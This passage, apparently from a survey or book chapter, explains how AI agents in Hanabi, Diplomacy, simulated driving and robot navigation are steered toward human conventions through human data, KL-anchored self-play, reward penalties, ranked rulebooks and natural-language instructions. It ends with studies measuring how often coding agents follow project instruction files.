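Most of the difference between people and level 5 came from hints that point to one card but are about another. Suppose every stack is at 1, and a player's partner points out a 3. The 3 isn't playable yet, so the hint seems wasteful. An experienced player may conclude that the partner can see the missing 2 in an agreed position in the player's hand, and play that card without any hint about it. Hanabi players call this a finesse.

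The clearest cases in the human games were 193 plays of a card that no hint had touched, made right after a colour hint about a different card. These plays were predicted to fail 69.6% of the time, but only 5.7% did. The gap of 63.9 points was far larger than for any of the five levels. It was 6.1 points for level 5, which hardly ever made such plays.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be the reason. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If the lower level never hints at one card to get another played, the next level has no reason to interpret a hint that way. More levels would probably not help, since the gap for these hints stayed low from the first level to the fifth.

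Level 5 scored higher than people despite its smaller gap, averaging 24.16 points compared with 18.52 for the human games. The gap measures how far players beat the literal odds, not how well they play. Someone who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero and never loses a life. People took more risks than level 5 and failed about twice as often, and a third failure reduces a game's score to zero. Level 5 also had the advantage of playing only with a copy of itself. Strong players can have a large gap too, since a second collection of human games averaged 23.45 points and had a gap of 27.62.

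The human figures come from an unusual group. Players on hanab.live follow a system of conventions that their community publishes and teaches, which makes much of it explicit. Even pairs who were nearly strangers had a gap of about 22 points, presumably because they had already learned the same system. Casual players might have a much smaller gap.

A positive gap is also only indirect evidence of a convention. It can arise when one player tends to point out playable cards and the other plays whatever the last hint touched. In simulations, such a pair reached a gap of 15.5 points. Their behavior counts as a convention only if each player acts that way because the other does, which the gap doesn't measure.

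### Partners who already have conventions

An agent without conventions can mislead a partner that relies on them. Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-1 agent with a level-5 agent. The level-5 agent treated colour hints as instructions to play, but the level-1 agent often gave them only to share a fact. The level-5 agent failed on 13.3% of the cards it played right after such a hint, compared with about 1% when its partner was a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than a pair of level-1 agents.

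People seem to have the same difficulty. Fukushima and colleagues analysed older games in which people played with one of three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints by considering what the person would do next, and the third just gave informative hints. Based on the literal evidence alone, the cards people played looked about equally risky with all three agents. Yet people failed on 34.4% of plays with the third agent, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the other two.

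These methods remove many private conventions, which is useful when agents from different developers have to work together and no custom exists yet. Off-belief learning can even arrive at a convention that people use, such as "play the card I pointed to", if it follows naturally from assuming that a partner is trying to help. The agreed position in a finesse and the side of the road to drive on don't follow from that assumption, so an agent has to learn conventions like these from the people who use them.

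### Whether cloned players keep human conventions

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a human proxy, which is a recording or learned model that stands in for a person. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced proxies for Hanabi, trained first to imitate players in more than 100,000 games from hanab.live and then improved with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these proxies. The first agents tested included some trained with off-belief learning and Fictitious Co-Play, and the results showed that current methods still have great difficulty with human-like partners.

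A proxy is a fair test only if it shares people's conventions. In an appendix to their study, Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 human games and another on the same number of level-5 games. Neither could play properly with a copy of itself, and the one trained on human games scored zero in every game. The researchers therefore paired each clone with level 5 and looked only at the clone's plays.

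| Situation | People | Human clone |
|---|---|---|
| Colour hint about a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Rank hint about a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone had learned the common convention well. Its convention gap for playing its newest card right after a colour hint about that card was 59.9 percentage points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. But it had lost the conventions that distinguish people from the agents. It still sometimes played a new card without a hint, as people do, and those plays failed 95.5% of the time.

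The researchers attribute the loss to the rarity of plays without a hint, which made up less than 2% of the human games. The level-5 clone, trained on equally little data, kept most of its source's conventions.

However, the choice of partner makes the result hard to interpret. Level 5 doesn't use hints about one card to get another played, so a perfect imitation of a human player would also have misread its hints. The level-5 clone didn't have this problem because its partner shared its conventions. Real people also struggled with the hand-written agents. When they played cards without a hint, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the 72.2% expected from the literal evidence. A fairer test would pair the human clone with people, or at least with a partner that gives these indirect hints.

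More data might also preserve the rarer conventions. When the researchers increased the level-5 clone's training data from 1,858 games to 20,000, the correlation between its pattern of gaps and the original's rose from 0.84 to 0.97. Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player proxies learned from about 60 times as many human games as the small clone and were then trained further. Fukushima and Puphal did not test these proxies, so it is unknown whether they would understand a finesse.

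## Using records of human behaviour to select the right convention

An agent can learn a convention from people without learning everything else from them. Training by reward in simulation, where experience is easy to generate, already produces agents that reach their goals and avoid collisions. But it gives no basis for choosing between solutions that earn the same reward, such as keeping left and keeping right. A few recordings of human driving can settle that choice, even if there are far too few to teach an agent to drive.

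### A few observations added to self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two sources in a method they called observationally augmented self-play, or OSP. The agent trains by self-play, but it also has a small set of records. Each record pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the existing group took there. The agent maximises

expected reward + *λ* Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the agent's policy gives the recorded action, the sum covers all the records, and *λ* sets their weight. The second term is zero if the agent is certain to act as the group did, and it falls steeply as the recorded actions become less likely.

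Suppose people keep left in the two-driver game, and the learner and its copy both keep left with probability *p*. Keeping left then earns 22*p* − 11 more than keeping right, so plain self-play ends on the left only if *p* starts above 50%. With *λ* at 1, one record of a person keeping left adds 1/*p* (the slope of log *p*) to the push towards the left. The total push is then positive whenever *p* is above 38%, so runs that start between 38% and 50% now end on the left instead of the right. With two records, the push is positive for every *p*, and all runs end on the left.

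A single record can also leave a run stuck. If *p* starts below 38%, training stops at about 12%, a mix that nobody drives by, because there the pull of the record balances the reward for matching a partner that mostly keeps right. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a constant *λ* can in theory create new equilibria, and that fading it out during training prevents this, though they kept it fixed in their own experiments without apparent harm.

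They also proved a result about a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's current policy. The records only set the initial action in each recorded situation. Records taken from a convention never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one possible record enlarges it.

The proof requires that this process always settles and that the game has strategic complements, meaning that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply does not move further away from it. Choosing a side of the road meets the second condition, but merging might not, because a few courteous drivers can give others more reason to push in.

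Lerer and Peysakhovich then tried OSP in their three games, placing each trained agent with partners that already had a convention. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for a newcomer to learn which side its group used. The newcomer earned almost as much as an agent trained with that group, while a clone trained on the same observations did poorly.

In the language game, a speaker could learn its partner's symbols from the records alone, because it only had to match three landmarks to three symbols. A listener also had to move to the landmark. Listeners trained only to imitate the records failed badly with fewer than about a thousand observations, while OSP listeners did well with far fewer.

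The stag hunt was harder because ordinary self-play never produced a pair that hunted together, so the researchers had to change the rewards to create hunting partners. Given a moderate number of observations of these partners, OSP agents often learned to hunt in the original game, and they earned more than pairs trained together by self-play. Records can therefore lead training to a convention that self-play alone would rarely reach.

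All the partners in these games were trained agents in a stable equilibrium, as the method assumes. Human records are messier, and *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that OSP may not be able to model partners of different skill levels from a large collection of mixed records.

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) reduces the number of records needed that pair a situation with an action by also using actions recorded without their situations. The paper compares the agent to a French driver in England, who can see that everyone stays on the left without knowing what each driver is responding to. A second network learns to tell the agent's actions from the recorded ones, and the agent learns to produce actions that the network can't tell apart from them.

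Matching the group's mix of actions narrows the choice of policies. With four equally common situations and two actions, there are 16 possible policies. If the group takes each action half the time, only six of them produce the same mix, and if it always takes the same action, only one does. In tests, the method brought agents closer to the group's convention with as few as two complete records. But Tucker and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative set of actions will push the agent towards a different convention.

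### Staying close to a human policy

Later methods train a clone on the records and use it as an anchor policy. The anchor gives every action a probability in any situation, and the agent pays a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy *π* and an anchor *τ* in one situation, this is

KL(*π* ‖ *τ*) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)).

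It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the agent favours actions that the anchor makes unlikely.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built this penalty into a planning method called piKL. If *Q*(*a*) is the reward the agent expects from action *a*, the agent maximises

Σ *π*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *τ*).

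At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. So *Q*(*a*) − *λ* ln(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)) must have the same value, *c*, for every action. Rearranging gives *π*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) exp((*Q*(*a*) − *c*)/*λ*), and since *c* only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1,

*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*).

Suppose the anchor gives the customary action a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, but the alternative earns 1 point more. The odds for the custom are then 9 to exp(1/*λ*). When *λ* is 0.5, the odds are 9 to 7.4, and the agent follows the custom 55% of the time. When *λ* is 0.1, they are 9 to 22,026, and the agent almost never follows it. If both actions earn the same, the rewards cancel out and the agent follows the custom 90% of the time, as in the anchor, whatever *λ* is.

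In a coordination game, the reward then strengthens the anchor's preference. Suppose two copies of an agent start from an anchor that keeps left only 55% of the time. Keeping left earns 1.1 points more than keeping right, so both copies learn to keep left more often, which increases the advantage. With *λ* at 1, they end up keeping left almost every time. This helps to explain why a little data can be enough, since the anchor only needs to favour the right convention, even if it would drive badly on its own.

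### Diplomacy and Hanabi with people

Starting from human data does not by itself keep an agent close to human play. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent that started from networks already trained on human data. Jacob and colleagues reported that, by the end of its training, the agent predicted only 37.8% of human orders correctly. DORA, which trained without human data, predicted 29.1%.

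With *λ* at 0.1, piKL, which plans with an anchor, predicted human orders about as well as the clone that served as its anchor, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did against six copies of that clone. With *λ* at 0.001, it was slightly stronger than planning without an anchor and predicted people better. In chess and Go, adding anchored planning to a clone made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves, perhaps because good players plan ahead too.

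*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, modelled the other players with a range of *λ* values, from high values that kept them close to the anchor to low values that let them mostly pursue reward. It used a low value for its own moves, so it could account for human-like behaviour in others without copying human mistakes.

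The researchers held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and accounts for their opponents' strength.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull to the anchor | 27% | 1 |
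| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Reward, with clones as opponents | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

DORA had beaten top players in the two-player game, but here the same method produced an average player, which scored slightly less than an equal share of the points. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the difference between Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance. The researchers don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

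Later in 2022, Meta's agent Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in English. Cicero first predicted what each player would do, then used piKL to look for better policies that stayed close to those predictions (Meta AI, 2022). *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game. English is a convention, and self-play without human data would almost certainly have produced a different language.

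An agent trained to play Hanabi with a clone can discover odd moves to which the clone happens to respond well. The same moves may confuse people, or make them quit because their partner seems to make no sense. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the agent close to human play while it learned to work with the clone.

Their agent always took the action with the highest value of *Q*(*a*) + *λ* ln *τ*(*a*). In the example above, it would follow the custom every time if *λ* were above 0.455 and never if *λ* were lower. When two actions have the same *Q* value, the agent takes the one people choose more often.

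The researchers also used piKL to model partners of different strengths, because a plain clone tends to play worse than the people it copies. Their final agent did better than human experts when each played with a varied group of strangers. In a second test, experts played repeatedly with the final agent and with an agent trained simply to play with a clone, and the final agent did better.

Reinforcement learning can make a clone of human play much more skilled. When Dizdarević and colleagues built proxies for human Hanabi players, their plain clones scored zero in 70.9% of three-player games with copies of themselves. After reinforcement learning that kept the clones close to human play, this fell to 0.3%.

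### Half an hour of human driving

Driving gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake that the anchor's training data doesn't show how to correct. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky used their clone, trained on half an hour of driving, as an anchor for self-play. In new scenes with replayed human traffic, the share of cars that collided fell from 27.3% with plain self-play to 14.7% with the anchor, but the share that left the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. The clone itself often left the road, and the researchers suggest that the agents copied some of its bad actions.

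Their simulator was slow, so the agents practised for only about 140 million steps. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large imitation model as the anchor instead of a small clone. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model had learned from all 500,000 training scenes in Waymo's dataset, and running it took so much compute that self-play stopped at a billion steps.

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues took the opposite approach, using small anchors and far more self-play. They called the method spiced self-play because a small amount of human data, like a spice, changes the result. The drivers received the same reward of +1 or −1 as in plain self-play.

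The researchers first trained an anchor on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving and then froze it. They trained a new policy from scratch by self-play to minimise

reinforcement-learning loss + *λ* × average KL(*τ* ‖ *π*), with *λ* = 0.075.

The average covers situations that the new policy reaches during self-play, so the anchor also affects how the policy acts after its own mistakes. Training ran for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

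The next table gives results from 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. In a clean trip, the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road. SMART is the system trained by imitation on 52 days of driving.

| Human data | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Clean trips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
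| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| 52 days (SMART) | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half of SMART's rate. Three hours brought them down to 0.6%, though the differences between the results for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are small enough to be due to chance. SMART's low share of clean trips is mostly due to trips it didn't finish.

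The collisions that still happened with an anchor were also milder. 2.0% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% of collisions with no human data.

However, half an hour of data barely changed the share of clean trips, because cars left the road more than twice as often. The recordings may partly explain this. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' actions, rounded to the options the simulator allows, the car crossed the edge of the road in 1.2% of scenes. An anchor trained on those actions could easily pass on the error.

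Drivers trained with ten minutes of human data did worse overall than drivers trained with none. They caused fewer collisions but were involved in more. The ten-minute anchor was weak, predicting new human actions to within a small margin 72% of the time, compared with 87% for the half-hour anchor. Slower driving might also explain some of the extra collisions, since a replayed car doesn't brake for a slow car in front.

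The KL penalty in spiced self-play runs in the opposite direction to the one in piKL, so the earlier formula does not apply. For a single choice, the best policy under the reversed penalty is

*π*(*a*) = *λτ*(*a*) / (*c* − *Q*(*a*)),

where *c* again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example, in which the anchor follows the custom 90% of the time and the alternative earns 1 point more.

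| *λ* | Custom followed under KL(*π* ‖ *τ*) (%) | Custom followed under KL(*τ* ‖ *π*) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.9 | 41.5 |
| 0.25 | 14.2 | 21.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 8.9 |

The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the anchor uses. A custom that lowers the agent's reward therefore becomes rare as *λ* falls, but it disappears much more slowly than with the unreversed penalty. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical in their work on games. The calculation suggests the form could matter more when the custom lowers reward and the penalty is weak, although a driving policy makes many linked choices and the values of *λ* can't be applied to it directly.

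### Why replayed traffic is a weak test

The collision figures come from a test with human proxies, which replay the movements of recorded drivers and can't respond to the car under test. If the car signals, slows down and edges towards a gap, a real driver might drop back to let it in or speed up to keep it out. The replayed driver does whatever the recording contains, so the test can't show whether the car can make a request that people understand.

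A car can even pass without paying attention to anyone, because its original driver got through the scene safely and everyone else still moves exactly as they did then. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the original driver's rounded actions, the car collided in only 0.4% of scenes, a lower rate than any policy in the table. A policy that has learned to follow a human path at roughly human speed automatically gets some of this protection.

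The definition of fault also leaves out some rude driving. A car counts as at fault in a collision only if the other vehicle is in front of it and it is moving towards that vehicle. This sensibly excludes collisions where a replayed driver runs into the car from behind, but it also excludes those where the car cuts in sharply and the driver behind hits it.

An agent can also become too specialised to recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly in replayed traffic. These agents caused at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than spiced self-play, but did worse among copies of themselves. A low collision rate with recordings is therefore not enough to show that an agent can deal with drivers who react.

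The researchers also picked the 200 scenes in which the test car's path crossed other paths most often. With replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9% without human data and 2.6% with half an hour of it. SMART's rate was now about the same as the latter, at 2.7%. With simulated cars that slow down for a vehicle ahead, the rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with half an hour and 3.6% with three hours. The benefit of human data is smaller and less consistent here, though these simulated cars are not a good substitute for people either. They follow the centre of their lane and adjust their distance to the vehicle ahead, but they don't signal other drivers to go first.

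Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality, so that each could respond to the other. The Diplomacy and Hanabi agents have already played with people who could change their plans, so the evidence for human anchors is stronger in those games than in driving.

### When an anchor is not enough

A driver who waits for someone to make a Pittsburgh left loses a second or two. Under the piKL formula, an agent follows a custom more often than not only if doing so loses it less reward than *λ* times the logarithm of the anchor's odds of following it. If the anchor follows the custom 90% of the time, the limit is 2.2*λ*. At 99%, it is 4.6*λ*, so a much more consistent anchor only roughly doubles the limit.

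Raising *λ* keeps the agent following customs that reduce its reward, but it also makes the agent repeat more of the anchor's mistakes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that their cars left the road more often as the penalty grew. They also say it is unclear whether this kind of penalty can make up for terms missing from the reward, such as a deduction for making someone else brake. Lerer and Peysakhovich left conventions among people with partly conflicting interests to future work.

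Data from places with different conventions can cause a more serious error. In the earlier example of two towns with opposite customs, the clone passed on the right 70% of the time in both. If two agents start from that clone as their anchor, passing on the right earns 4.4 points more than passing on the left, so they learn through self-play to pass on the right nearly always. They will then be wrong at almost every meeting in the second town, where the clone chose correctly 30% of the time.

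Like the clone, the agent needs an input that distinguishes the towns. Cornelisse and colleagues cite other work that used self-play with an anchor, along with road maps and the starting positions of cars, to adapt driving policies to new cities. A map can show the direction of each lane but is unlikely to show that drivers at a certain junction yield to the first car turning left.

Some conventions will be missing from the recordings. The half hour of data in these experiments consists of 200 nine-second clips, all from Waymo vehicles driven by people. If none of them shows a funeral procession, the anchor would probably drive into one, and the penalty would push the agent to do the same. The agent can't learn the custom through self-play either, because the simulated cars are copies of it and have no reason to form a procession or wait for one.

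Planning ahead doesn't solve this either. Hu and colleagues added a search to their Hanabi agent because its actions in unfamiliar situations could be arbitrarily bad. The search simulates a few moves and avoids those that lead to a much lower score. Breaking up a funeral procession doesn't lower a driver's score, so such a search wouldn't avoid it.

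## Stating the convention in rewards, formal rules or instructions

A developer who knows that drivers wait for funeral processions can state the custom without recorded examples, as a penalty in the reward, a formal rule for a planner, or a sentence for a language model. A penalty requires a way to detect violations in the simulator. A formal rule requires this too, and the developer also has to specify which other rules it overrides. A sentence requires neither, but the model has to work out how it applies in each situation.

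### A penalty for passing on the wrong side

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to move around one another. The basic reward favoured reaching a goal quickly and penalised collisions and near misses. With this reward alone, the robots developed conventions of their own. In one version, two identical robots passed each other on the right, as pedestrians in North America usually do, but two robots of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. These habits depended largely on the network's starting values and the random training cases.

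The researchers then gave a robot a small penalty whenever an oncoming robot was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right, so it did better to keep the other robot on its left. They defined similar zones for overtaking and crossing, and mirrored the zones to teach the opposite custom. The table gives the robots' preference for the right-handed rule in random two-robot encounters.

| Training | Passing (%) | Crossing (%) | Overtaking (%) |
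|---|---|---|---|
| No side penalty | 90 | 68 | 37 |
| Right-handed penalty | 98 | 85 | 83 |
| Left-handed penalty | 2 | 15 | 14 |

Without the penalty, the robots passed on the right but usually overtook on the right as well, which mixed two human systems. With the penalty, they always chose the correct side in perfectly symmetrical encounters, but still broke the rule when following it would have meant a long detour. The preference was weaker with four robots, at 88%, 71% and 70% for the right-handed version.

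Chen and colleagues specified what not to do, which they argue is much easier than describing how people pass each other, such as when they start to turn and how far. The penalty zones could also be imprecise, because the penalty only has to break a tie. Zones 30% smaller led to much the same behaviour, though after 1,250 training episodes instead of 700. Larger zones could make training unstable.

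A small penalty can fail in the two-driver game. If a driver loses 1 point for keeping left, keeping left is better only when the other driver does so more than 54.5% of the time, instead of 50%. A run that starts at 60% still ends with both cars on the left, each losing a point at every meeting. Only a penalty above 11 points would remove that equilibrium. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem, as some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. They solved it by randomly mirroring the robots' paths during training, which gave the robots experience of both sides.

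The right-handed policy then steered a real robot at walking pace through a campus building, where about ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it. In ten runs, a safety driver never had to intervene. The researchers write that the robot generally respected the norms, but they do not report how often it passed people on the correct side.

Later work has kept the same basic reward terms. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots trained by reinforcement learning, reports that every system it covers rewards arrival and penalises collisions and getting uncomfortably close to people. Penalties for breaking social norms are optional.

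### Nine reward terms for driving

City driving needs a longer list of reward terms. GigaFlow, a large self-play system, trained its drivers without human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gives GigaFlow's reward as the sum of nine terms.

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching each waypoint and the destination | 1 |
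| Collision | Penalises hitting anyone, more at higher speed | 0 to 3, plus a speed charge |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh acceleration and jerk | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Rewards facing the right way and staying centred | Two weights, up to 0.025 and 0.0075 |
| Velocity | Rewards forward progress | 0.0025 |
| Reverse | Penalises reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
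| Stop line | Penalises crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Penalises each moment spent moving | 0.000025 |

Where the table gives a range, the simulator drew a new weight for each car in each episode and gave that weight only to that car. As a result, some cars ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. The simulator also varied the cars' size and handling, removed some traffic lights, occasionally blinded up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles, and caused up to 10% to brake for no reason.

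Some of these choices correct side effects of others. Because the training method discounts later rewards, a car facing a very long red light could earn more reward by running it. The researchers therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, and found that the trained cars also waited at longer red lights.

On nuPlan, a test built from real traffic recordings, GigaFlow scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. In tests based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by imitation. When all the cars were copies of GigaFlow set to drive safely, they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. On a measure of how realistic simulated traffic looks, GigaFlow scored 0.62, below both the best model trained on human data (0.66) and recorded human driving (0.72).

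These tests provide little evidence about unwritten conventions. GigaFlow's cars did not have to discover which side of the road to use, because the map gave every lane a direction and the reward penalised driving against it. nuPlan includes recordings from Pittsburgh, but in the version used to test GigaFlow, a simple rule-based program drove the other cars. Those cars don't follow the local custom of waiting at a green light for someone turning left, so a policy could do well without knowing it.

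Right of way is harder to write as a reward than the direction of a lane. Sisask and colleagues trained cars with a reward that did not cover stop or yield lines, and set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with such a line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though the line gave it priority. Hiding the line from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter, so they had learned to decide who went first without relying on the line.

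At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them 15% of the time. The researchers suggest a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian, which a simulator can check easily. But they have not found a general way to tell whether a car has yielded at a line, because a car that slows down may only be preparing to turn, and one that keeps going may have had plenty of room. They propose learning this from human data, as spiced self-play does. Cornelisse and colleagues call extensive reward engineering brittle and labour-intensive.

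### Rules with an order of priority

In a weighted reward, enough of a small benefit can outweigh a serious violation. Censi and colleagues' *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposed rulebooks, which prevent this by ranking the rules. Each rule gives a possible trajectory a violation score of zero or more. If the rules are in a strict order, the planner compares two trajectories on the highest rule first and uses a lower one only to break a tie. Developers can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other, or use different rankings in different places.

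Signal temporal logic is one way to calculate the violation scores. It expresses requirements about how measurements change over time, and it measures how comfortably a trajectory meets them. Take "wait behind the line until the junction is clear", where clear means that the nearest approaching car is at least 40 metres away. Let *b*(*s*) be how many metres the car is behind the line at time *s*, and *g*(*t*) how far the nearest approaching car is beyond 40 metres at time *t*. The score is

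max over *t* of min(*g*(*t*), the smallest *b*(*s*) before *t*).

Suppose a car waits 2 metres behind the line while traffic passes within 30 metres, and sets off when the nearest car is 45 metres away. At that moment *g* is 5 and the smallest *b* so far is 2, so the score is 2. If the car had crept 1 metre over the line while waiting, the score would be −1. A planner can use these numbers to improve a trajectory, which it could not do with a yes or no. The developer has to choose the 40-metre threshold, and has to either count a metre of creeping as much as a metre of missing clearance or rescale one of them.

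*Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that, like SoRTS, searches through manoeuvres with the help of a policy learned from pilots. The planner uses this logic to restrict the search to manoeuvres that follow federal rules.

### A truck, a solid line and an oncoming car

Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in front of a robotaxi on a street with a solid centre line. The truck will leave in three minutes, and driving around it takes 6 seconds. An oncoming car will arrive in 7 seconds, and the road behind that car is empty. The robotaxi can wait for the truck to leave, go at once, or let the car pass and then go.

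The developer has ranked four rules, with the most important at the top. Each cell gives the size of the violation in seconds.

| Rule | Wait for the truck | Go at once | Let the car pass, then go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 3 seconds clear of oncoming traffic | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Don't block traffic for more than 30 seconds | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't cross a solid line | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't lose time | 180 | 0 | 8 |

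Temporal logic can supply the first row. If the robotaxi goes at once, it gets back into its lane with 1 second to spare, so its score is 1 − 3 = −2, a violation of 2. That rules out going at once, however much time it would save. The other two plans tie on the first rule, and letting the car pass and then going does better on the second.

A weighted reward could lead to a different choice. If it subtracted 3 points for each second of missing clearance and 1 for each second of delay, going at once would lose 6 points and letting the car pass would lose 8. The penalty for the line would be the same for both plans, so the robotaxi would pull out in front of the oncoming car.

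If the developer ranked the rule against crossing a solid line above the rule against blocking traffic, the robotaxi would wait three minutes. A rulebook therefore requires the developer to take a position on bending traffic law that other people can inspect, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

The ranking also leaves out what the oncoming driver might do. Suppose that driver slows and flashes the headlights, which locals understand as an invitation to go first. The first rule still forbids going until the measured gap is large enough, and by then the driver may have stopped waiting and driven on. The developer could add an exception for drivers who have yielded, but would then have to define yielding, which Sisask and colleagues could not do.

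### A sentence that selects an equilibrium

Hu and Sadigh used ordinary language to choose between conventions in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023). A person writes an instruction, and a program describes the current situation in words. A language model then estimates how likely each action would be for someone following the instruction. In one version of the method, the agent learns to take the action with the highest value of

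*Q*(*a*) + *λ* ln *p*(*a* | situation, instruction).

This is the formula Hu and colleagues used to keep a Hanabi agent close to human play, with the language model in place of the clone. If the instruction is "keep left" and the model gives left a probability of 0.9, the formula adds 2.2*λ* to the advantage of keeping left in the two-driver game. With *λ* at 1, runs that start with the cars keeping left more than 40% of the time end on the left. Without the instruction, they would have to start above 50%. As with Chen and colleagues' penalty, the instruction only has to make the convention common enough that the ordinary reward favors it too.

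In Hanabi, one instruction led the agents to use colour hints to get cards played, and another led them to use rank hints. People coordinated better with an agent when they knew its instruction, because it had become a shared convention, like the published system that players on hanab.live share.

To write an instruction, the developer has to know which convention people use and be able to put it into words, but doesn't need recordings or a formula for violations. "Keep left" is easy to state, but an instruction for the Pittsburgh left would need to cover the first car in the queue, green arrows, second lanes and perhaps the wave.

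### Instruction files for coding agents

In many software projects, programmers now write such instructions for coding agents in a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file covers how to build the software, where tests go and which style to use, and the agent loads it at the start of a session.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files with the changes agents then made in 268 real projects. The researchers used a language model to extract the instructions, then generated a small program to check each one that should leave visible evidence. This excluded instructions like "Run the linter", because the finished code doesn't show whether anyone ran it. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change.

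On average, agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change, so agents could only follow them always or never. But even among instructions with at least five relevant changes, agents always or never followed 86.2%. An agent that ignores an instruction once will therefore probably ignore it again, which a project could at least detect and correct.

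The exact rates are uncertain. In a manual check of 94 of the programs, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Other programs passed changes to which the instruction did not apply. The study also did not compare these agents with agents that lacked the file, so some of the compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway.

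In a controlled test, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 checkable policies and gave agents 500 programming tasks. The agents had to prepare a complete contribution, including tests, documentation and a commit message. The test covered four models, none of them among the strongest now available.

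The agents solved most of the tasks but violated 43.1% of the policies that applied. In one case, an agent's code for Django, a web framework, passed every test but checked a true-or-false value in a way the project's guidelines forbid. About half of the violations happened during the work, so someone looking only at the finished code would miss them.

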